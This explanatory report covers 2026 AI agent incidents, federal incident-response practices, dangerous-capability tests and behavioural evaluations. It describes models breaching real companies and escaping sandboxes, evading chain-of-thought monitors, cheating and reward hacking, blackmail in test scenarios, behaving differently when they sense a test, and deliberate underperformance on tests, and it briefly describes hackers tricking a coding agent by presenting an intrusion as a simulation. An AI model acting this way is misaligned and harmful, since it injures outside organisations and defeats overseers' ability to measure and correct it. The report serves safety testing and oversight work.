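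The models were still partly at fault. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. The model's reasoning showed that it had recognized the system was real, but it did not stop. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which then ran on a security company's computer.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during tests that Irregular also ran. Google said the model stopped each time (TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*). Irregular told Google in late July, but Google confirmed the incident only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Google defended its silence by comparing the intrusions to a bug bounty, in which companies reward outsiders for finding security flaws (Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI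 model breached three real companies in May test*). The comparison is weak because a company with a bug bounty has invited outsiders to look for flaws.

The UK government's AI Security Institute saw similar behavior in its own cyber tests, recording 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake online identities. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the others involved Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

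TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts about 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The article puts the true number above 80, but it was written by an executive at Mitiga, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem.

### Pausing and resuming

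After the breach, OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each job before letting it resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, partly because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs tested the new safeguards and provided what OpenAI called "more evidence of alignment". That phrase leaves a lot to the company's judgment, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a restarted run had met the condition. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*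 (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents.

The events of early July show why the conditions for a restart matter. OpenAI's security team had closed one known escape route and removed exposed passwords before evaluations resumed. But it had not dealt with the agents' tendency to look for escape routes, and they found new ones within days.

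### The federal practices of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because a recent executive order directs agencies to use the new term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The practices are voluntary and mainly concern organizations that train or test highly capable agents.

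The document defines a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without being instructed to and that compromises the operator's rules, controls or security measures. An action does not count if an outsider tricked the agent into it. The OpenAI case clearly fits. Anthropic could argue that its models were following instructions to attack a target, but the agencies list exploiting a weakness caused by human error as an example of a control incident.

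The National Law Review sets out the ten practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | Give agents only the access they need; allow connections only to approved addresses |
| Prepare | 2. Prepare staff and the organization | Hold drills, bring in outside auditors, assess risk before a run |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Watch the model, its software and the network; plant decoys that reveal an escaped agent |
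| Detect | 4. Test and protect the monitors | Attack the monitors in exercises; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyze evidence | Keep weights, checkpoints and records of what agents did |
| Respond | 6. Shut down unwanted activity | Stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and cancel passwords they obtained |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before resuming | Rebuild from clean copies and check that every control works |
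| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Tell the organizations whose systems the agents entered |
| Report | 9. Notify the government | Meet legal duties, then share further details voluntarily |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Publish details early, where appropriate |

The risk assessment applies to training runs, evaluations and deployments. The organization should start or resume any of these only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This makes particular people responsible for the decision and keeps a run from restarting by default once engineers have fixed a fault. However, those leaders also want the run to go ahead, and they don't need anyone outside the organization to approve it. One assessment may cover several runs. This saves work, but an assessment from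 the spring may no longer describe what a model has learned to do by the summer.

Under the seventh practice, a developer should verify, before resuming, that the new controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. Such a test before OpenAI's restart in July might have shown the company that it had repaired the library but still had no reliable way to notice the messages.

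The agencies also warn against recovery methods that make later misbehavior harder to detect. If a developer penalizes a model whenever the monitor raises an alert, the model may learn to keep misbehaving without triggering alerts.

The Mitiga executive mainly objects that the document is written for AI developers, although the organizations their agents entered were not training or testing agents. Those organizations depend on the developer to tell them about the intrusion, which can take a long time. According to the executive, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents reached a government health portal. Many companies keep security logs for only 90 days, so a victim notified this late may have almost no time to save the evidence.

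The practices may still acquire some legal force. The National Law Review predicts they will become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, which could matter if a victim sues. Congress is also considering a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

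## Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers need to find out how much harm a finished model, or a late checkpoint close to it, could do or help someone else do. Most tests cover four areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, and the skills a model would need to escape its developer's control. Testers usually cannot recreate the harm itself. For example, they cannot have a volunteer make a pandemic virus to see whether a chatbot helps. They measure a proxy instead, and much of the disagreement over results is about how closely the proxy matches the real outcome.

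### How a test is built

Test design starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, how, and which steps would be hardest for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses two in biology. The "High" threshold concerns a novice who wants to make a known pathogen, and "Critical" mainly concerns an expert who wants to design a new one. OpenAI believes the novice's main obstacle is hands-on laboratory skill, especially knowing what to do when an experiment goes wrong.

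The designers then look for tasks that can represent the hard step. For a test called TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out 52 laboratory procedures they had used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps. They then wrote three questions for each procedure. In each question, someone makes a realistic mistake and gets a bad result, and the model has to work out what went wrong. These versions of the procedures are not online, so the model cannot recall the answers from its training data.

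Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, a process they call elicitation. They improve the prompts, give the model tools, let it work for longer and take the best of several attempts. Sometimes they train it further on similar tasks. Weak elicitation is probably the easiest way to get a reassuring result by accident. OpenAI calls its scores a lower bound because someone with more patience or a better setup might get better results from the same model.

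A model's score means little without human scores on the same questions for comparison. Twelve independent experts took TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI set its warning level at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 48.4%.

Developers should set this level before they see the score, just as they should decide in advance which results would stop a training run. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic left its levels unclear when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for biology and hacking, released in November 2026. Scores rose, but Anthropic judged that the model had crossed no new threshold in either area, and readers could not tell what score would have led to a different judgment. Even a level set in advance can be little more than an informed guess. OpenAI set the levels for its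 newest biology tests largely through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary.

### Why testers want a version that does not refuse

A released model refuses many of the questions in these tests, which makes the scores unreliable, because a model that declines to answer gets the same mark as one that does not know. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge someone would need to make a biological weapon, with a warning level of 80%. Astra scored 63.3%, below the warning level, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer.

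Those figures correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers, so the model would have scored between 38 and 54 points if it had answered every question. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for biological risks before its release, leaves refused questions out of its own scores. Here that would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. This method assumes the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which may be wrong if it refuses the hardest ones.

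A better solution is to test a helpful-only version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. Safeguards may fail, because an attacker might talk the model out of refusing, or steal the weights and train the refusals away. Testers therefore want to know what the model can do without safeguards, so that the developer can decide how strong they need to be. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an unreleased variant that had neither trained refusals nor biology filters, alongside variants that kept some or all of them. SecureBio found mixed changes since earlier models and no clear jump in biological ability.

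Helpful-only versions of a model do not always score higher than ordinary versions. On one protein test, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and its ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is sensible when the aim is to measure the model's maximum capability.

### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could help a novice. All four cover laboratory work that has gone wrong or that depends on experience.

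| Test | Warning level | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 virology questions, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions on published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 questions on unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four after the adjustment, and OpenAI treats it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

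The tests for Critical ability are different because an expert designing something new needs predictions more than advice. One test uses SHP2, a common human protein. The company Velocity Bio had measured how each of 411 small changes to the protein affects its activity, but had not published the results. The model is given about half of the measurements and must predict the rest. Its predictions are scored by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60. Astra scored 0.40, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.30. Astra also scored below the threshold on the three other tests of this kind, so OpenAI did not rate it Critical.

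The protein is harmless, and OpenAI chose it only because the same skill could help someone design a pathogen. OpenAI tests much less for chemical weapons because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results of its biology tests to rate both risks.

### Measuring the help that people get

These tests examine the model alone, but the threat models describe a person using it. To measure how much a model helps a person, researchers run a controlled trial, often called an uplift trial. They recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to two groups. One group works with the model, and the other has only the internet or an older model. Both get the same task and the same amount of time, and graders score the results without knowing which group produced them. The difference between the groups' scores shows how much the model adds to what people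 could already do with the internet or the older model.

Anthropic ran such a trial for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos series. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's April 2026 system card, virology plans made with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the still older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete plan. The trend is worrying, but Opus 4.5 did better than the newer Opus 4.6, which suggests that a difference of one failure may be due to chance.

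Trials with people are expensive and therefore small, so chance can strongly affect their results. Suppose 12 of 40 people succeed with a model and 8 of 40 succeed without it. The model seems to raise the success rate from 20% to 30%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +29 percentage points. The result is therefore consistent both with a model that gives no help and with one that more than doubles a novice's chances.

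Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by giving teams of experts 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific problem with the model's help. thezvi quotes the results. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was. The estimates of time saved are weaker evidence than a controlled trial because they depend on people's guesses about what they would have done without the model.

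### Cyberattack

Cyber tests can be much more realistic than biology tests, because a copy of a real program on an isolated computer has the same flaws as the original. OpenAI's threat models include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance that causes billions of dollars in losses.

Irregular, the testing firm involved in the Anthropic and Google incidents, tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which the model tries to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. Some of Astra's successes used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges it classes as "Elite".

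OpenAI's own experts had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 copies of itself working in parallel. It broke through the browser's protections in 29 hours, but the experts later found that this build lacked some of the public release's defenses. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Its attack on the operating system succeeded in less than 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattack.

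Anthropic tests a narrower skill in CVE Rediscovery, which checks whether a model can find 1,829 already published flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote where Anthropic says the two models are roughly level on its other cyber tests.

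Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 has reached the second tier of its cyber scale, which requires a model to run whole operations by itself and develop new methods of attack. This does not mean that Mythos 5.2 is less dangerous than Astra, because each company sets its own thresholds. Scores are also hard to compare. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 76.3% for its model and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on a test of long attacks, but notes that each laboratory's score comes from different tasks. It gives no cyber score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

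### Automated AI research

A model that can do AI research could leave everyone else less time to prepare for its successors. OpenAI tests one part of this work with 41 real faults from its own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra fixed 78% of them, which was below OpenAI's threshold for a High rating. The next version passed that threshold two months later. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model with High ability in AI self-improvement.

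Anthropic checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own progress, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it has not. This measure is closer to what people worry about than any set of tasks is. But the company can measure the pace only after its staff have used models for some time, and it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from one model.

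The answer for Mythos 5.2 was less clear. Anthropic estimated that progress was 1.88 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and judged that the model did not cross the threshold. thezvi objects that 32 of 100 repeated fits of the data gave a figure of 2 or more. The objection is statistically correct, because an estimate whose interval includes the threshold cannot show that the company is below it. The day after the release, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

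### Skills for escaping control

To escape its developer, a model would first have to break out of the computers that contain it. OpenAI built Sandbox Bench to test this, using software similar to the programs that contain its own models. Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. Astra broke out of most of the programs that run code, but got past only one of the three gateways that control outgoing connections. Each program is a single layer of defense, so breaking one would not be enough to escape.

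The model would also have to hide what it was doing. Developers currently monitor much of a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Astra reasons without these notes, using competition mathematics problems rated by how long a person would need to solve them. Astra could solve about half of the problems that take a person 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached that success rate only on problems that take a person under four minutes. When told what its notes could contain, Astra complied 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol.

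The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether the model could get past a monitor. OpenAI tested this by giving Astra ordinary coding tasks with a private instruction to break out of its sandbox. Astra sometimes fooled a monitor that read only its notes, but never one that could also see its actions. These results concern what the model can do when told to, not whether it would do so unprompted or deliberately do badly on a test.

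### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a model makes 60 independent attempts at an attack and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the success rate is below about 5%. With more attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a close estimate of this upper limit.

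If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker who makes ten independent tries has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^10).

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 60 | 5% | 40% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |

The first row applies to Irregular's seven Elite challenges. If they are a fair sample of very hard targets, and Astra had one attempt at each, its seven failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 35%. The true rate may be zero, but seven failures are too few to show it.

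The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often are not. If 60 attempts consist of ten tries at each of six tasks, and the model fails all ten tries at a task for the same reason, the testers have learned about as much as they would from six attempts. The upper bound is then 39%. The calculation also assumes that an attacker faces the same odds as the testers. Someone with better tools, or a few weeks to train the model further, may succeed more often.

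Repeated tries help most when the attacker can recognize a success. A hacker can tell immediately whether a break-in worked, but a novice with ten plans for growing a virus may not know which one is sound, and each laboratory attempt takes time and money. The 40% figure is therefore more realistic for cyberattack than for biology.

### Ruling out a danger

A test can rule out a danger if a model fails tasks that are easier than causing the real harm. In ExploitBench, a model gets the source code of a browser component, a description of a known flaw and the change that fixed it, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. A model that cannot do this with so much help is very unlikely to find and exploit an unknown flaw by itself. Success does not show that a model is dangerous, because it may still be harmless without the help.

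A test is saturated when models score near its maximum. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The score may be inflated, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and then used a different published flaw from memory. Either way, the test can no longer show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, or whether the next model is better.

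One way developers respond is to write harder or fresher tests. OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI has also retired its older hacking contests and a protein test in which some checkpoints inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test software. Good replacements require unpublished data or many hours of experts' time.

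Developers can also assume that a model is dangerous before tests confirm it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026, before the model's cyber tests were complete. This is the safer course when tests have not settled how capable a model is, though the company may restrict the model unnecessarily if it turns out to be weaker than feared.

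The remaining option is to rely on the judgment of people who know the model well. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are fully saturated and that the company now relies on "vibes". Informed judgment has some value, and METR also used it when it called full automation of Anthropic's research by Mythos 5.2 unlikely. But outsiders can't check an impression the way they can check a test score against a threshold.

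### How far the tasks resemble real attacks

Even a good test leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The model usually gets a clear goal, working tools, and often the source code. Nobody is defending the target, and a failed attempt does not alert anyone. Irregular's results support this objection, since Astra found plenty of new flaws but did not defeat a fully hardened target. The first browser attack also supports it, since it worked on a version of the browser with some defenses missing.

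However, Astra needed only 12 more hours to defeat the public version. Tests can also understate what a model does for skilled users. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, a gain that looks modest partly because the scores are close to the maximum. When Mozilla used both models to search for flaws in its Firefox browser, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1, a Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security.

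AI agents have also taken part in real attacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and other companies in July had no permission to attack them and no special help with the targets. Mediasat describes an August case in which hackers attacked seven companies with the help of Cursor, a coding agent, after presenting the intrusion to it as a simulation. These cases are evidence that success in cyber tests has some bearing on real attacks, though they do not show how often such attacks succeed.

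The objection is stronger in biology. Astra beats most experts on written questions about virology, but the expert teams that worked with Mythos 5.2 produced nothing that graders considered very feasible. Someone still has to do the laboratory work, and making an experiment succeed takes more than answering questions about a failed one. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory trials with people could change its High rating for Astra.

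## Tests of how the model behaves, and models that notice the test

Developers need to know a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do without being told to, as well as its capabilities. A model that often tries to escape but always fails is a nuisance, while one that could succeed may be dangerous if people give it millions of tasks, even if it tries in only one of every 10,000.

Capability scores are a poor guide to how a model tends to behave. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a study in which five models each made 475 attempts at hacking exercises with clear rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models cheated without being prompted to, at rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute found no clear link between a model's ability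 and how often it cheated, and thought that training methods explained much of the behavior.

### Temptations in simulated work

The basic method is to give the model a job in a simulated workplace that contains a temptation. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which the model handles a company's email. The emails show that an executive plans to shut the model down and is hiding an affair. The testers watch whether the model tries blackmail. Other scenarios might offer it someone else's password, or a failed experiment that it could report as a success.

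Some simulations imitate work inside an AI company. UK AISI had pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 help with simulated safety research and checked whether they sabotaged it. A model that sabotaged real safety research could make later models less safe in ways that are hard to detect.

A fair scenario gives the model an honest option, such as reporting that it cannot finish the task. Testers also vary the instructions, because a model that stops cheating once it is told the rule may have misjudged what the user wanted. *Section 4a*, from the same online summary of Mythos Preview's system card as *Section 2*, gives results for graphical desktop tasks with an instruction not to cheat. Mythos Preview still cheated 3.8% of the time and the older Opus 4.6 cheated 31.6% of the time, so misunderstanding can't explain most of the older model's cheating.

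### Automated investigators

People can write and read only so many scenarios, so developers give much of this work to other models. In an automated behavioral audit, an investigator model receives a short description of a situation. It writes the background material, plays the user, and can invent the results of the tested model's tool calls. It can also change its approach during the conversation, for example by adding pressure when the tested model hesitates. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception or willingness to help with misuse, and staff can read the worst cases.

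In its audit of Mythos Preview, Anthropic added real tools in a sandbox to make the test sessions more realistic. It ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, or only about two per scenario. If a model misbehaves 5% of the time in a scenario, two sessions have about a 10% chance of showing it.

An audit also covers only the situations somebody thought to include, and a low average can hide a high rate in one of them. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5, similar to Opus 4.8's. In August, UK AISI published the results of 43 runs of a hacking exercise in which it had deliberately left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%), Mythos 5 went beyond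 the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

In its system card for Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in cyber tests. Its audit of the model also covered attempts to hack targets outside the permitted scope.

### Written reasoning and internal activity

Testers want to know why a model misbehaved, because the reason helps them predict what it will do elsewhere. An agent that took a password because it misread its instructions needs a different remedy from one that knew it was breaking a rule. The model's chain of thought often shows which of these happened, as it did when some of OpenAI's agents reasoned that entering Hugging Face's systems was probably unauthorized.

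The written record is sometimes incomplete, however. In the UK study of cheating, some models wrote almost no reasoning for the step that broke the rules, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Others worked through whether an action counted as cheating and then did it anyway. When asked afterward, the models both identified their own wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time.

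Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for evidence that the model never writes down. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers try to match patterns in them to concepts. The Insider describes a method of Anthropic's called J-lens, which finds patterns that influence what a model might say later, even if the model never says it. In one case, researchers asked a model to improve a system's performance, and it forged the results file instead. Patterns for "manipulation" and "realistic" were active as it did so.

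This evidence is suggestive, but the labels are the researchers' interpretation. A pattern labeled "manipulation" might also be active when a model is only reading about manipulation, so researchers need to check what happens when they suppress the pattern.

### The sandbox test of Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic reported on a test of whether its models respect the limits of their environment. It placed them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security lists how often each model used credentials or files that Anthropic had placed outside the sandbox:

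| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance. If each model faced 1,800 scenarios, 3.1% is about 56 of them and 3.3% is about 59. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily be chance.

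The result is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 is much more likely than Mythos 5 to follow the rules when a task can't be done without breaking them. In everyday use, Mythos 5.2 should break out of sandboxes much less often than the 3.1% seen in the test, because most real tasks have a legitimate solution and most real sandboxes are stronger. Mythos 5.1 broke the rules in 21% of the test scenarios, but when Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of that model, it found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of responses. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one scenario may involve many responses and a monitor misses some cases. Even so, the gap between them suggests that situations like those in the test are rare in ordinary work.

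Even a low rate in everyday use can produce many incidents. At a rate of one in 10,000, a company whose staff requested 10 million responses would see 1,000 cases. Most might be harmless, and Anthropic says the cases it found were attempts to finish the user's task. The total matters most when a single case could do serious damage.

How often a model cheats under one kind of temptation is also a poor guide to how often it will cheat under another. Gray Swan, a startup that tests models independently, measured how often models resort to reward hacking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the rates as 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 4.1% for both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards.)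 But peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that on a different set of traps Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

### Models that notice the test

All these rates apply to real work only if a model behaves the same way there as it does in a test. It may not if it has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it is probably in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

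The 96% figure should be interpreted carefully, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then dismiss the idea. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a stricter measure that Anthropic uses in the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator reviews each audit transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

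Counting how often models write about being tested is a weaker method. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, according to internal readings, Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing so. Written remarks can also become more common for trivial reasons. Mythos Preview made about 30% more of them than Opus 4.6, but *Evaluation Awareness*, another page of the online summary, attributes this mainly to more refusals and a change in their wording.

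A small calculation shows how awareness can spoil a good result. Let s be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, q its rate of misbehavior when it does, and r its rate when it believes the work is real. The overall rate is then:

s × q + (1 − s) × r

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test (q) and 20% of the time when it doesn't (r). If it suspects a test in 90% of the test scenarios, it misbehaves in 2.9% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real situations with similar temptations, it misbehaves in 18.1% of them. A model that misbehaves 2.9% of the time whatever it believes would get the same test score, so testers need to know q and r separately to tell the two models apart.

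Two experiments suggest that models can behave very differently when they recognize a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in the email scenario, but patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active inside it before it began to answer. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed those patterns, the model sometimes threatened the executive. In the other experiment, peralice took a task on which Claude models cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single environment. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, so it may have become better at recognizing traps without becoming much more honest.

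Suspecting a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. A model that believes nothing is real may take less care, as Claude did when it mistook real companies for part of an exercise. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 notices tests but gives little idea of whether noticing them makes its behavior look better or worse, or by how much.

Anthropic's researchers concluded that earlier signs of this behavior were not malicious, and Transformer compares it to the way people behave better when someone is watching. That may be right, but an innocent reason for behaving differently makes a test just as unreliable as a malicious one would.

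### Sandbagging

A model that can recognize a test of dangerous capabilities might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers possible reasons, as summarized in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A person might instruct the model to do it, or the model could do it to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

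A model could avoid a warning by deliberately failing a small share of the tasks. Suppose it can solve 40 of 100 tasks and the warning level is 30. By getting 11 of those 40 wrong, it would score 29 and avoid the warning. Testers would see 71 failures, 60 of them genuine, and the other 11 could look like ordinary mistakes. Sandbagging would also invalidate the upper limit calculated from a run of failures, because deliberate failures are not evidence of the model's true success rate.

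Elicitation offers some protection, since a short round of training on similar tasks may bring out an ability that the model was hiding. Testers can also present the same task once as a safety test and once as routine work, and treat a gap between the scores as a warning sign. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites findings that models perform worse when a test appears to concern safety than when it appears to measure capability, including a report that OpenAI's Astra covertly underperforms on safety research. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, which is somewhat reassuring, but monitoring is weakest against a model that makes its failures look natural.

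Awareness of being tested can also inflate a model's capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a test of web research, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. A tester who corrected only for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would then raise an estimate that was already too high.

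### What testers have tried

The most direct remedy is to make tests more realistic. Early scenarios often contained obvious clues, such as invented company names or a secret that appeared at exactly the right moment. Business Standard reports that Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. This has probably removed some clues, but Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this suspicion makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict.

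Realistic tests could also miss a badly misaligned model that behaves well whenever there is any chance of a test and acts on its own aims only once it is sure that the situation is real. Brazilek and Ornament therefore propose making real work look more like a test, so that the model never becomes sure. So far this is only a proposal. It would not show what the model would do if it did become sure, and it might make models less careful in real work.

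Developers can search records of a model's real use for the behavior they tested for and see whether the rates agree. This avoids the problem of building a convincing imitation of real use. After its cyber incidents, Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. This is the best evidence on severe cases of that kind, but it comes only after the model has had the chance to do harm, and it depends on the reviewing model recognizing harm. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology concludes that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual release with live monitoring.

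Researchers have made the most progress on internal measurements. They can now detect suspicion that a model never writes down, and the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 shows that they can sometimes suppress it and see how the model's behavior changes. With enough trials, this could give testers a rough estimate of r, the rate of misbehavior when a model believes the work is real. But suppressing the concept "fake" may also disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, so some of the blackmail might be a side effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

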